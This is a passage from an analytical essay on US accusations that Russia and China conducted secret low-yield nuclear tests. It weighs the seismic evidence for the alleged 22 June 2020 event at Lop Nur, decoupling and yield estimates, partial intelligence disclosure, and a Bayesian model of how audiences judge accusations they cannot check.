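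The best evidence on the other side is more recent. In his speech, Ashley said that China and Russia had weakened a joint statement by the five nuclear powers that would have affirmed a uniform understanding of zero yield. In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department wrote that efforts to discuss definitions of testing among the five had failed. Russia did not cancel its promise by declining to repeat it, and it may have seen no reason to oblige a government that had refused to ratify the treaty. But an honest government would have lost very little by repeating the promise, so it was reasonable to ask why Russia wouldn't.

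A government could cite another treaty to argue for more freedom. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty defines an explosion as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister", meaning the container around the device. The State Department interprets this as a physical breach of the container. On that reading, Russia need not report a supercritical experiment if it expects the container to hold. So Moscow and Washington already had one agreement under which some self-sustaining chain reactions don't count as explosions. The CTBT doesn't define an explosion, so a Russian lawyer looking for a loophole could try to use this definition. But Russia's public statements about a ban without any threshold rule out that argument.

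Morrison left the legal question open. He said that if Russia agreed that the treaty banned any yield, its actions raised doubts about its compliance, but if it thought the treaty allowed some latitude, it might believe it was complying. But he also accused Russia of contradicting its own statements about the treaty's scope. That accusation makes sense only if Russia had publicly accepted a strict ban, and Ashley had said an hour earlier that it had not.

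The question matters because it affects what Washington considers itself free to do. Krepon compares the dispute to one over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s. Government lawyers concluded from the negotiating record that the Soviets had never clearly accepted certain limits on testing new kinds of missile defence, although the treaty's negotiators thought they had. This suggested that the United States need not observe those limits either. Krepon expected opponents of the test ban to use the same method.

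### Why nobody could disprove it

Gottemoeller's testimony is the hardest evidence for the accusers to explain, because she had access to intelligence and spoke only three and a half years before Ashley. But she spoke only about this century, while the State Department's period begins in 1995. If all the tests that produced yield took place in the 1990s, she and the August report could both be right, although Ashley's claim that Russia was still testing would be wrong. The agencies may also have learned something new after 2015.

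A clean public record is weak evidence in any case. Russia began flight tests of the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in 2008. Ford recounts that the United States still stated in its compliance reports from 2010 to 2013 that no issues had arisen under the treaty. It made the violation public only in 2014. Ford also quotes a 1985 report in which officials admitted that they were keeping other compliance issues secret.

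Russia denied the charge. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called it "a crude provocation", and Ryabkov said Russia was fully observing both the treaty and its moratorium. According to The Moscow Times, Vladimir Shamanov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament's lower house, said that nuclear tests "cannot be carried out secretly", which is true of large tests but not of the kind Ashley was describing. Russia had also denied that the 9M729 was a violation, so its denial was weak evidence that the charge was false.

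Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, told Reuters that its network had detected no Russian tests. He was "pretty confident" that the network would not miss a "militarily significant" explosion, but that phrase excludes the smallest explosions. In a hydronuclear experiment, the conventional explosive that squeezes the plutonium can release more energy than the nuclear reaction. From a distance the experiment looks like a small chemical blast, and a sealed chamber keeps in any radioactive gas. Krepon, who doubted the accusation, accepted that such an experiment would be very unlikely to leave a seismic trace.

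The network also depends on the countries that host its stations. Finnegan (2019) reported in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* that several radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data after an accident at a Russian military test facility on 8 August 2019, and that a senior Russian official said the country did not have to share the data. The accident happened after Ashley's speech and was separate from the tests he alleged, but it showed that a government can withhold readings from its own territory when others most want them.

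Satellite images were also inconclusive. Analysts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), who monitor Novaya Zemlya using open sources, had seen no alarming activity. Two years earlier they had spotted a new facility there. Jeffrey Lewis, one of the analysts, thought it was probably for subcritical tests and compared it to the American facility in Nevada. His explanation is reasonable, but satellite images can't show whether the plutonium inside goes critical, so they are equally consistent with Ashley's claim about capability and Russia's denial.

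Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, doubted that Russia was using tiny tests to develop new warheads. He thought that if Russia was testing at all, it was probably checking that its existing weapons were safe and reliable, which he did not consider militarily significant. Kimball cites a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study which found that very low-yield tests help only with simple warheads with yields below ten tons, whose job conventional weapons can already do. Ashley disagreed, saying that tests above zero yield give a country more confidence that its designs work.

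Hecker's argument makes a large secret programme less likely, since Russia would be risking a scandal for little gain. It is weaker evidence that Russia has never carried out such an experiment. Weapons scientists may want data that would not change the military balance, and Russian leaders may not have thought the risk was great if they believed nobody could prove anything.

### Reasons for belief and for suspicion

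The strongest reason to take the claim seriously is Russia's conduct elsewhere. It had developed, tested and deployed the 9M729 while denying any wrongdoing, and in 2018 it had used a nerve agent it was not supposed to possess in Britain. A government willing to do these things might well allow its scientists to conduct tests with a nuclear yield of a few pounds. The National Interest adds that the Russian press has carried reports of hydronuclear tests since the 1990s. These reports did not come from American intelligence, but they are not proof either.

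Krepon wrote that the accusation "may be true", but he doubted it because American intelligence agencies had been wrong about Soviet and Russian testing before, and he suspected them of confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects to see. The earlier mistakes were errors in reading seismic signals, and the 2019 assessment probably did not rely on seismology, so they cast less doubt on it than they first appear to. But they show that confident officials can be wrong, and in 2019 no outsider had the data to correct a mistake.

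Krepon also found it odd that officials had announced the finding at a think tank rather than in the compliance report a month earlier. Nobody said the evidence was new. Kimball suggested that political appointees might have reinterpreted old intelligence. The August report is consistent with Kimball's suggestion because the period it covers begins in 1995, but an agency that had only just learned of old tests would write the same thing.

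Opponents of the treaty stood to benefit. Bolton had become national security adviser, and in March four Republican senators had written to ask President Trump whether he would consider "un-signing" the CTBT. Sarah Bidgood of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies suspected that, unless there was credible new evidence, the official was reviving an old issue to portray Russia as an unreliable partner and prepare the way for abandoning other agreements. Morrison's comments at Hudson gave some support to this suspicion. He said that if Russia and China were going to conduct a certain kind of activity, one had to ask whether the United States was "not also allowed" to do so.

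However, the Trump administration did not withdraw the signature. At the same event, James Anderson of the Pentagon said he had complete confidence in the existing arsenal without testing, though the government might reconsider one day. Bolton's presence is a good reason to ask for evidence of what happened on Novaya Zemlya, but a political motive for publicising a finding does not make it false.

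The United States and Russia could have investigated the dispute without publishing any intelligence. The CTBT allows states to consult about a dispute even before the treaty enters into force, and Lewis and Kimball proposed that the two countries open their test sites to each other. A Russian presidential adviser had suggested something similar in 2002, including extra sensors at the sites, though Russia expected the United States to ratify the treaty first. When Gordon asked whether Washington had proposed such measures to Moscow, Morrison said he would not conduct diplomacy in public.

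### Later compliance reports

In its 2020 report, the State Department discussed the law in more detail but expressed more doubt about the facts. It again assessed that Russia had conducted experiments that created nuclear yield, but admitted that it did not know "how many, if any, supercritical or self-sustaining nuclear experiments" Russia had conducted in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* described this as an apparent retreat from earlier claims. It was certainly a retreat from Ashley's suggestion that testing was continuing. According to Ford, however, the department still found that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to meet the zero-yield standard.

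The same report also raised a concern about notification. Every year Russia has to tell the United States how many underground tests it plans for the following year, and it had declared none. The department wrote that "information may indicate otherwise". Russia might be releasing nuclear energy from a canister, in which case it should have given notice, and the United States would then have had the right to carry out verification activities. The word "may" makes the accusation tentative, and the department left the supporting information in a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists criticized the report in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game, Despite Offering Little Evidence*.

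The edition covering 2020 came out under President Biden and repeated the charge. This weakens the theory that the charge was merely a pretext for leaving the test ban treaty, because Biden's administration supported the treaty and had no plan to leave it. But the new officials may have relied on the old assessment without re-examining it closely.

In April 2025, in what appears to be the latest edition of its report, the State Department (2025) reported no new developments for 2024. It wrote that earlier reports had assessed that Russia had conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests" without notification since 1996. "Supercritical" is a much clearer accusation than "created nuclear yield" because it means that a chain reaction sustained itself. But the department still gave no date, yield, number of tests or method of detection. It mentioned continuing uncertainty about Russia's activities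 at Novaya Zemlya and said that more information might be available at a higher classification.

By then, officials could use the accusation without presenting new evidence. In October 2025, Trump announced in a post quoted by Deep Cuts that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis". In February 2026, DiNanno, who had been promoted to under secretary of state, said that the president was prepared to resume testing because of Russian violations and alleged Chinese tests, according to The Washington Times (2026).

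## What did partial disclosure achieve in the 2026 accusation against China?

The accusation against China was more specific than anything American officials had published about Russia. On 6 February 2026 DiNanno gave the date of the alleged test, 22 June 2020, and eleven days later a colleague added the exact minute of a tremor, its magnitude and the station that recorded it. These details allowed seismologists to check the records. They found a signal at the stated time, but no outside seismologist has established that a nuclear explosion caused it.

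### From hints to a date

American officials had hinted for years at Chinese testing. Ashley's 2019 appearance at the Hudson Institute drew attention for his remarks about Russia, but he also questioned whether China was observing its testing moratorium. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* says he spoke of preparations for low-yield activity. That August the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association. Those words could cover permitted subcritical experiments, and the department did not conclude that China had broken the test ban. The department raised concerns again in April 2020. According to CSIS's *Decoding the Latest U.S. Report on Arms Control*, press articles at the time highlighted the possibility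 that both Russia and China had produced a nuclear yield.

The U.S. government seems to have had suspicions about the summer of 2020 that same year. Two people familiar with American monitoring of China's nuclear sites told *The Washington Post* that DiNanno was most likely referring to internal reports of low-yield activity at Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang. Those reports circulated in the State Department and the Pentagon in 2020, according to the article, which RSN reprinted as *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*. If the two people are right, Washington kept the matter out of its public reports for more than five years.

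American officials were also considering a nuclear test of their own. The heads of the national security agencies discussed the idea at a meeting on 15 May 2020, five weeks before the alleged Chinese test. Some saw an American test as useful leverage in arms talks with Moscow and Beijing, according to an anonymous official cited in Lee's *Trump Administration Discusses Resuming Nuclear Tests*.

President Trump made the accusation before any official gave details. He cited Russian and Chinese tests to justify his order of 30 October 2025 to test "on an equal basis", according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP). His energy secretary soon played down the order. People kept asking the administration what "equal" meant, and DiNanno presented the Chinese test as part of the answer.

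DiNanno made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the day after New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired. It takes up four sentences of a long speech, which the American delegation circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. He said that China had already set off nuclear explosions and was preparing tests with planned yields of hundreds of tons. He said that the Chinese army had used decoupling to conceal the explosions because it knew they violated test ban commitments. He also said that China had conducted "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. The Arms Control Association calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the CTBT.

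DiNanno said China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, but he gave no yield for the 2020 test. Many people missed this distinction. *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026), in *China Daily*, described the accusation as covering tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, including the one in June 2020. Robert Floyd of the CTBTO also issued his first statement in response to reports of tests of that size. Some of the early argument was therefore about a larger explosion than the United States had alleged.

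### What Washington released and what it kept

Initial checks outside the government found no evidence of a test. Floyd said on 6 February that his network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that he had searched the public seismic data for the day of the alleged test and found no sign of an explosion near the test site. The State Department told NPR that it would release more information soon.

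Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave details of the event on 17 February, again at the Hudson Institute with Rebeccah Heinrichs as host. He remarked that people on social media were looking hard for the event and that he would make it easier, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). He gave the time as 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, the station as PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, and the magnitude as 2.75. *The Washington Post*, in an article carried by Jewish World Review, interpreted this as an attempt to dispel scepticism about DiNanno's claim.

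Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which miners set off a row of charges in quick succession. He did not publish the waveforms or measurements behind this judgement. Instead, he said that he was a scientist and had personally examined the data.

| American claim | Supporting detail released |
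|---|---|
| Something happened on 22 June 2020 | Time, station and magnitude |
| It happened "right near" Lop Nur | No coordinates |
| It was an explosion | Yeaw's description of the signal |
| The explosion was nuclear | None |
| China used decoupling | None |
| The army hid the tests because it knew they were forbidden | None |
| China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons | None |
| China has conducted other tests | None |

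Yeaw declined to give the yield. He also declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, according to Connecticut Public's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The United States very probably has, or believes it has, evidence beyond seismic data. A seismogram can't show why an army hid an explosion or the planned yield of a test that hasn't taken place. To learn those things, an intelligence agency would normally need an intercepted message, a document or an informant. So although DiNanno released no evidence for his claims about motive and planned yield, he told China something about that evidence by making them. If Chinese officers did discuss how to hide a test, Beijing now has reason to look for a leak.

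*Science*'s *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) lists other evidence that might exist: pictures of a containment vessel before workers installed it, conversations among weapons scientists, or radioactive particles collected by an American sampling aircraft. Osugi notes that nobody has announced detecting radioactive material. Without that evidence, he finds it hard to see why Washington is so confident.

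### What others found at 09:18

On the day Yeaw spoke, the CTBTO announced that its stations had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time he gave. However, Floyd would not name a cause from these data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation reported nothing on 6 February and two events on 17 February, and he suspects some contact with the American government. A simpler explanation is that the network's published catalogue misses many small events in this part of Asia, while an analyst who knows the exact minute can search the raw recordings for a much weaker signal. The seismologist Ivan Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that the catalogue is complete only down to about magnitude 4. The two statements are also compatible, because in the first Floyd said only that he had found nothing that looked like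 a nuclear test. Yeaw treated the change as an admission, complaining that the organisation had claimed after Trump's October announcement that it could detect any test anywhere, and had now "come late to the party" by acknowledging limits.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear explosions, also found a small signal from the region at 09:18. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. The Arms Control Association quotes NORSAR's finding that the signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

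This conclusion is much weaker than Yeaw's, although both rest at least partly on the same recording. Yeaw said he had since looked at "additional data", which may explain the difference. SWP also states that national monitoring stations recorded the event, but it does not name the stations.

The public location data weaken the accusation because they do not place the source at the test site. The CTBTO put the two events at 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. Both points are more than 100 kilometres from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). SWP places the event beneath the test site, which does not fit these coordinates. However, a weak signal at a single station gives only a rough position, and NORSAR said it could not tightly constrain the location, so the source could still have been at the test site.

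Outsiders could do little with only a date, as two earlier searches show. In one, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington checked several geological databases. They found one tremor of magnitude 4.1, about 200 kilometres from the test site and 10 kilometres deep, and dismissed it as unrelated. It struck at 6:38 p.m. local time, more than an hour after the exact time Yeaw later gave.

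Kitov reprocessed the CTBTO's recordings with a more sensitive method. Using 76 well-recorded past events as templates, a computer searched for weak signals with the same shape, which can reveal events about ten times weaker than a standard search does. He had only the date, without a time zone, so he processed three days. He found 30 candidate events in an area roughly 750 kilometres across, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, so he thinks most came from open-pit mining and other industry. An analyst would still have to confirm each one, but they suggest that small tremors are common in the region during working hours, occurring about every 80 minutes on average. A faint signal at 09:18 is therefore unremarkable unless something else distinguishes it.

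Satellite images did not help settle whether China tested in 2020. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They concluded that this neither supported nor disproved the charge, because China could have tested elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible. Other analysts have seen much construction since. In *Science*, Renny Babiarz of the imagery firm AllSource Analysis judges that two recently dug shafts are "most likely" for tests that produce a yield. His judgement supports the claim that China is preparing to test, but it is not evidence about whether China tested in 2020.

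### How large would the explosion have been?

Readers can estimate the yield for themselves from the magnitude. The following calculation is an illustration using a standard relation for explosions in hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of the yield in kilotons is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27. The yield is therefore 0.0054 kilotons, a little over 5 tonnes of TNT. This assumes the explosion was coupled, meaning the device was packed tightly in rock.

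If China decoupled the explosion, the true yield was larger than 5.4 tonnes. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences report in which the strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, weakened the signal 70-fold. That factor would raise the yield to about 380 tonnes. But the same report gives a factor of only 20 to 40 for other rock, which would mean about 110 to 220 tonnes, and China's past tests at Lop Nur were in granite and similar rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, though a surface salt lake is different from a thick underground salt deposit. For long, tunnel-shaped cavities, Kitov gives a factor of only 5 to 10, based on chemical explosions, which would mean 27 to 54 tonnes.

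These figures are rough. Seismologists derived the relation mainly from much larger explosions, and Yeaw did not say which magnitude scale he was using. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude nearly doubles or halves the estimated yield.

Published estimates are similar. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, initially told NPR that a coupled explosion would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons. Osugi reports that NORSAR then put the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. SWP gives 10 tons and attributes the figure to the State Department, although Yeaw had declined to give a yield in February. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told *Science* that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the signal.

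| Source of estimate | If coupled | If decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | About 5 tonnes | 110–220 tonnes in hard rock; 380 in salt |
| Dando, in Connecticut Public | Perhaps tens of tons | Hundreds of tons, or even a kiloton |
| NORSAR, in Osugi | 3–15 tonnes | Not given |
| SWP | 10 tons | At least 200–400 tons |

The tremor is compatible with a test of a few hundred tons only if China used decoupling. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are less powerful. This argument is circular because SWP obtained the large yield by assuming decoupling, and Washington has withheld the evidence for decoupling. Without that assumption, the estimated yield is only a few tons, which a lorry-load of ordinary explosives could produce.

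Decoupling in hard rock is also difficult. Kitov calculates that hiding one kiloton would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and he warns that vaporised material could seep to the surface through cracks and reveal the test. He thinks only thick salt would contain it completely. According to the National Academies report, the tester also cannot be sure beforehand how much a cavity will weaken the signal. These are reasons for doubt, but a test of 100 or 200 tons would need a smaller cavity, and a country determined to hide one might accept the risk.

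### What could have caused the signal

The released facts fit several explanations:

- It may have been a small earthquake. The region has many, including one of magnitude 4.8 close to the test site on 27 February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that its waveforms looked more like those of past earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests. That was feasible because the event was strong enough for stations as far away as Alaska to record it well. At magnitude 2.75, the ground motion is roughly a hundred times weaker.
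- A mine or construction project may have set off one large charge. Yeaw ruled out the usual pattern of mining blasts, but that argument does not exclude a single explosion of a few tons.
- China may have carried out a permitted military experiment with chemical explosives. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that it may have wanted to learn what a decoupled test looks like so that it could detect those of other countries. The United States carried out similar experiments with conventional explosives between 2021 and 2023.
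- It may have been a nuclear test of a few tons without decoupling, or a larger one with decoupling. Either would break the zero-yield standard.
- A safety test may have gone wrong. Engineers check that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if one part of its conventional explosive goes off by accident. In 1957 an American test of this kind unexpectedly yielded 500 tons, according to Rodgers and Bermudez.

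China may also have tested that day without causing this tremor. According to UNITED24 Media, *The Washington Post* reported on 9 March that American agencies believed China had conducted a series of "very-low-yield" tests in recent years. Nobody has defined the term. A hydronuclear test of a few pounds could not have caused a tremor of magnitude 2.75, which would take about 5 tonnes, nearly 3,000 times the four-pound limit for such tests. If the secret reports from 2020 describe a test that small, the seismogram recorded a different event.

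The two events are harder to interpret than either side suggests. The cavity left by an underground explosion may collapse and produce a second tremor, and SWP regards the 12-second gap as a sign that this is "precisely what happened". *Science* notes that two small earthquakes could produce the same pattern. The CTBTO's estimated positions are also about 60 kilometres apart, whereas a collapse would occur at the site of the explosion. The estimates may be wrong by that much, but then they are not evidence for a collapse or a connection with Lop Nur. Yeaw mentioned only one explosion and no second event.

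Chinese seismic data could narrow the possibilities. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told *Science* that China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to outsiders, and that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings of the event. Recordings from several stations close to the source could establish its position and depth. A depth of several kilometres would point to an earthquake, since nobody digs a test chamber that deep.

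China has not explained the event in the accounts published since. Its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, did not address the charge directly on 6 February, according to GMA Network. Five days later the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. In August SWP still complained that Beijing had offered no convincing alternative explanation. China's failure to explain the event deserves some weight now that outsiders know the minute it occurred, because an innocent government could release the recordings with little harm to itself. But China is generally secretive about its nuclear programme, and it might refuse so that it is not expected to answer every future accusation in the same way.

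### Did the detail help the accuser?

Partial disclosure helped in one important respect, by allowing independent bodies to confirm a signal. Before 17 February, Lewis, the CTBTO, and Rodgers and Bermudez had all searched and found nothing near the test site, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that nothing had happened. Once Yeaw gave the time, two independent bodies confirmed a signal, and the argument turned to what had caused it.

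The release also revealed little about intelligence sources and methods. PS23 belongs to the IMS, so China already had access to the recording. Few sanitized disclosures contain a detail that is both checkable and safe to publish. Richard Weitz, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, sees a benefit in the release because it showed Beijing how well the United States can detect nuclear activity. But it may also slightly help China hide future tests. If China did test that day, it now knows that its precautions didn't keep the signal from reaching Makanchi, and it can use a larger cavity or a smaller device next time.

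However, the public evidence is much weaker than the accusation, and this hurt the accuser. Yeaw had said that the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", but within two days NORSAR said that an earthquake was possible. He had also said "right near" Lop Nur, but the CTBTO's coordinates were more than 100 kilometres away. Wright told *Science* that nothing released so far could be explained only by an explosion, only by a nuclear test or even only by an event at the test site. Nobody could have challenged Ashley this way in 2019, because he gave no details to check. Yeaw might have persuaded more experts by claiming only that the tremor was consistent with a test that other intelligence had revealed.

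The strength of the tremor as evidence depends on how US analysts chose that minute, which Washington has not disclosed. If an informant or an intercepted message had indicated a test at 09:18 and the analysts then found a tremor in the seismic record, that would be strong confirmation, since such a close match would be unlikely by chance. But if they began with a suspicion about the summer of 2020 and searched the recordings for something suitable, they would probably have found a tremor whether or not China had tested, given how many small ones Kitov found in three days. The published facts are the same in both cases. The government could say which case applies without publishing an intercept, but doing so would confirm to China that such a source existed.

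Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the claim seriously partly because secret intelligence may support it. SWP also accepts that protecting sources is an understandable reason for withholding more. Both are trusting Washington about evidence they have not seen. For readers who do not share that trust, the evidence consists of a faint tremor, an active test site and the word of an administration that wants to test.

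The timing also invites suspicion. Rodgers and Bermudez offer an innocent explanation for the delay. The American experiments of 2021 to 2023 may have taught analysts to recognise electromagnetic or atmospheric signs of a decoupled test, allowing them to reinterpret old data. This would explain why DiNanno was much more definite than earlier compliance reports. But it is speculation, and it does not explain why the April 2025 report did not mention the alleged test, an omission TWZ noticed. SWP considers it no coincidence that the accusation came just after New START expired, when Washington was arguing that any new treaty must include China.

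### Testing "on an equal basis"

The administration openly connected the accusation to its own plans. DiNanno introduced it as an explanation of Trump's order to test. Yeaw said that testing on an equal basis meant responding to a standard, for which people should "look no further than China or Russia," and that it did not mean returning to multi-megaton atmospheric explosions. When Heinrichs asked what to expect, Yeaw pointed to China's preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and said "That's a basis." He added that the president had not yet decided what to do.

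Yeaw's standard therefore comes from the part of the accusation that nobody outside the government can check. On the released evidence alone, an equal American response might be an explosion of 5 tonnes, or no nuclear explosion at all. The tremor can reasonably be read as an explosion of hundreds of tons only if the explosion was decoupled, and the claim that China planned tests of that size rests entirely on secret intelligence.

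The accusation may also have a legal use. According to SWP, the American moratorium contains a clause allowing the United States to resume testing if another state tests, and the charges against China and Russia might provide the justification. Under a Clinton-era directive, the government could carry out a basic test with few instruments within six to ten months. A fully instrumented test would take two to three years.

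Supporters of testing have cited the released magnitude. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues that 2.75 is far above what a hydronuclear test would produce, making the Chinese test much more significant. His comparison is correct if the tremor was a nuclear test, but the magnitude cannot establish that it was. Yeaw also quoted a former director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, who warned in 1999 that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if rivals could test undetected while it observed a strict zero-yield limit.

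Whether or not the accusation is true, an American test would be a poor remedy. China has conducted 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so Chinese scientists would learn more from each new test. SWP and Rodgers and Bermudez both conclude that China would gain more than the United States if everyone resumed testing. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if the administration insists on testing, the powers could agree to permit and monitor very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons. That would end the dispute by allowing most of what the United States accuses China of doing, but it would also mean abandoning the zero-yield standard.

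Washington also made the accusation easier to dismiss by linking it to its own testing plans. China could call it a pretext and quote the American president in support. Osugi was more cautious and thought the connection between the accusation and a resumption of testing was still unclear. An administration that wants to test has a motive to believe and publicise such intelligence, whether or not the intelligence is sound.

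### Private talks and an experiment in Nevada

While the public argument stalled, the administration was quietly holding talks with China about its growing arsenal amid doubts over its compliance with the test ban, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 25 September 2026 quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In private, the United States could in principle show China more evidence than it shows the public, but China is also the government from which it most needs to protect its sources.

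Five days later NNSA carried out its decoupling experiment in Nevada. It used chemical explosives, so it was not the test Trump had ordered. In *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), published in The Straits Times, Reuters noted that Washington had accused China of hiding this type of explosion. The results may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 recording. The United States still needed such an experiment in 2026, which is a reason to doubt that the seismic evidence alone could have justified Yeaw's certainty, though other intelligence could have.

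On 6 October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Atwood and Winkie wrote in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) that the Trump administration was pushing for the visits, but CNA reported that China had raised the idea first. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the two sides discussed test sites as well as laboratories. It stressed that the contacts were informal, took place mostly around meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and had produced no agreement. Reuters could not verify CNN's report. An American official said that Trump and President Xi Jinping did not discuss the visits when they met in September, according to the Russian state outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026).

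If China did propose visits, it had changed its position. The Biden administration had invited observers from the other nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined. The accusation may have given China a reason to show that it had nothing to hide. China may equally have wanted to see the Nevada site after hearing that the Americans planned to test there, or to make an easy gesture that would reduce pressure to join talks on limiting its arsenal. The available reports do not show which.

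Inspectors might learn what happened on 22 June 2020 by visiting Lop Nur, if China let them bring instruments, but a tour of laboratories would reveal nothing about it. Sensors that measure small changes in gravity and electrical resistance at the surface can find underground cavities, and seismometers can map them by recording how artificial vibrations pass through the ground. A large chamber in hard rock should still be there years later or, if it collapsed, have left damaged rock. But the inspectors would need to know where to search, and the CTBTO's two estimated positions are 60 kilometres apart, and neither is on the test site.

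## How do audiences judge a claim they cannot check?

An outsider who hears the United States accuse China of testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020 cannot inspect the American evidence. Whether they believe the accusation will depend on how likely such a test seemed to them beforehand and how much they trust the United States. In *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) combined these two factors in a formula and tested it on people in four countries that side firmly with neither the West nor its rivals.

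### Prior belief and the accuser's record

Suppose a listener thinks, before hearing an accusation, that the accused is guilty with probability p. The listener also remembers the accuser making a correct claims and b wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives the listener's belief in guilt afterwards:

belief = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

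The top of the fraction covers the case where the accused is guilty and the accuser is right, and the bottom adds the case where the accused is innocent and the accuser is wrong.

Suppose a listener initially thinks an accusation has a 0.3 probability of being true. If the accuser has been right three times for every time it was wrong, the listener's belief rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or 0.56. If the accuser has been right only once for every two errors, belief falls to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1.4), or 0.18. Chaudoin and Lim call the rise persuasion and the fall backlash. If the accuser has been right as often as wrong, belief stays at 0.3.

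The accusation also changes how much the listener trusts the accuser. The listener doesn't know whether the new claim is correct, so they treat it as correct with a probability equal to their updated belief in guilt. In the first example, the accuser's expected accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.71 even though the accusation was persuasive, because it contradicted the listener's earlier view. Under these formulas, trust rises if the listener already thought guilt more likely than not, and falls if they thought it less likely.

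| Belief in guilt beforehand | Accuser's record, right to wrong | Belief afterwards | Trust before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 to 1 | 0.56 | 0.75, then 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1 to 2 | 0.18 | 0.33, then 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 3 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.75, then 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 1 to 2 | 0.54 | 0.33, then 0.38 |

Trust changes this much only because the listener remembers just three or four earlier claims. After 400, one more would hardly affect it. But the direction of the change matters to a government that makes repeated accusations, because each accusation against a country that most listeners think innocent makes the next one less persuasive.

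It is hard to set a and b when the evidence is secret, because so few accusations are ever settled. A listener who counted only the settled American claims about secret Soviet and Russian nuclear tests would find two wrong (the yield estimates of the 1980s and the 1997 tremor) and none right. Counting the missiles in Cuba and Russia's banned 9M729 missile as well would make the listener more trusting, while remembering Iraq's missing weapons of mass destruction would make them less trusting. Reasonable people can start with very different levels of trust in the same government.

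The model is also a poor fit for an important kind of accuser, a government that would accuse a rival regardless of the facts. The model assumes that a source is equally likely to be right whether the accused is guilty or innocent. But this government's accusations would carry no information, so a rational listener would ignore them rather than become more convinced that the accused is innocent. Such backlash is rational only if the accuser is more likely to accuse an innocent country than a guilty one, which is hard to believe of any government. When backlash does occur, resentment of the accuser seems a likelier cause than Bayesian reasoning. Chaudoin and Lim claim only that prior belief and trust together predict whose beliefs will shift and in which direction. They leave open whether people reason as the model describes or favour the conclusion they prefer.

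### An experiment in four countries

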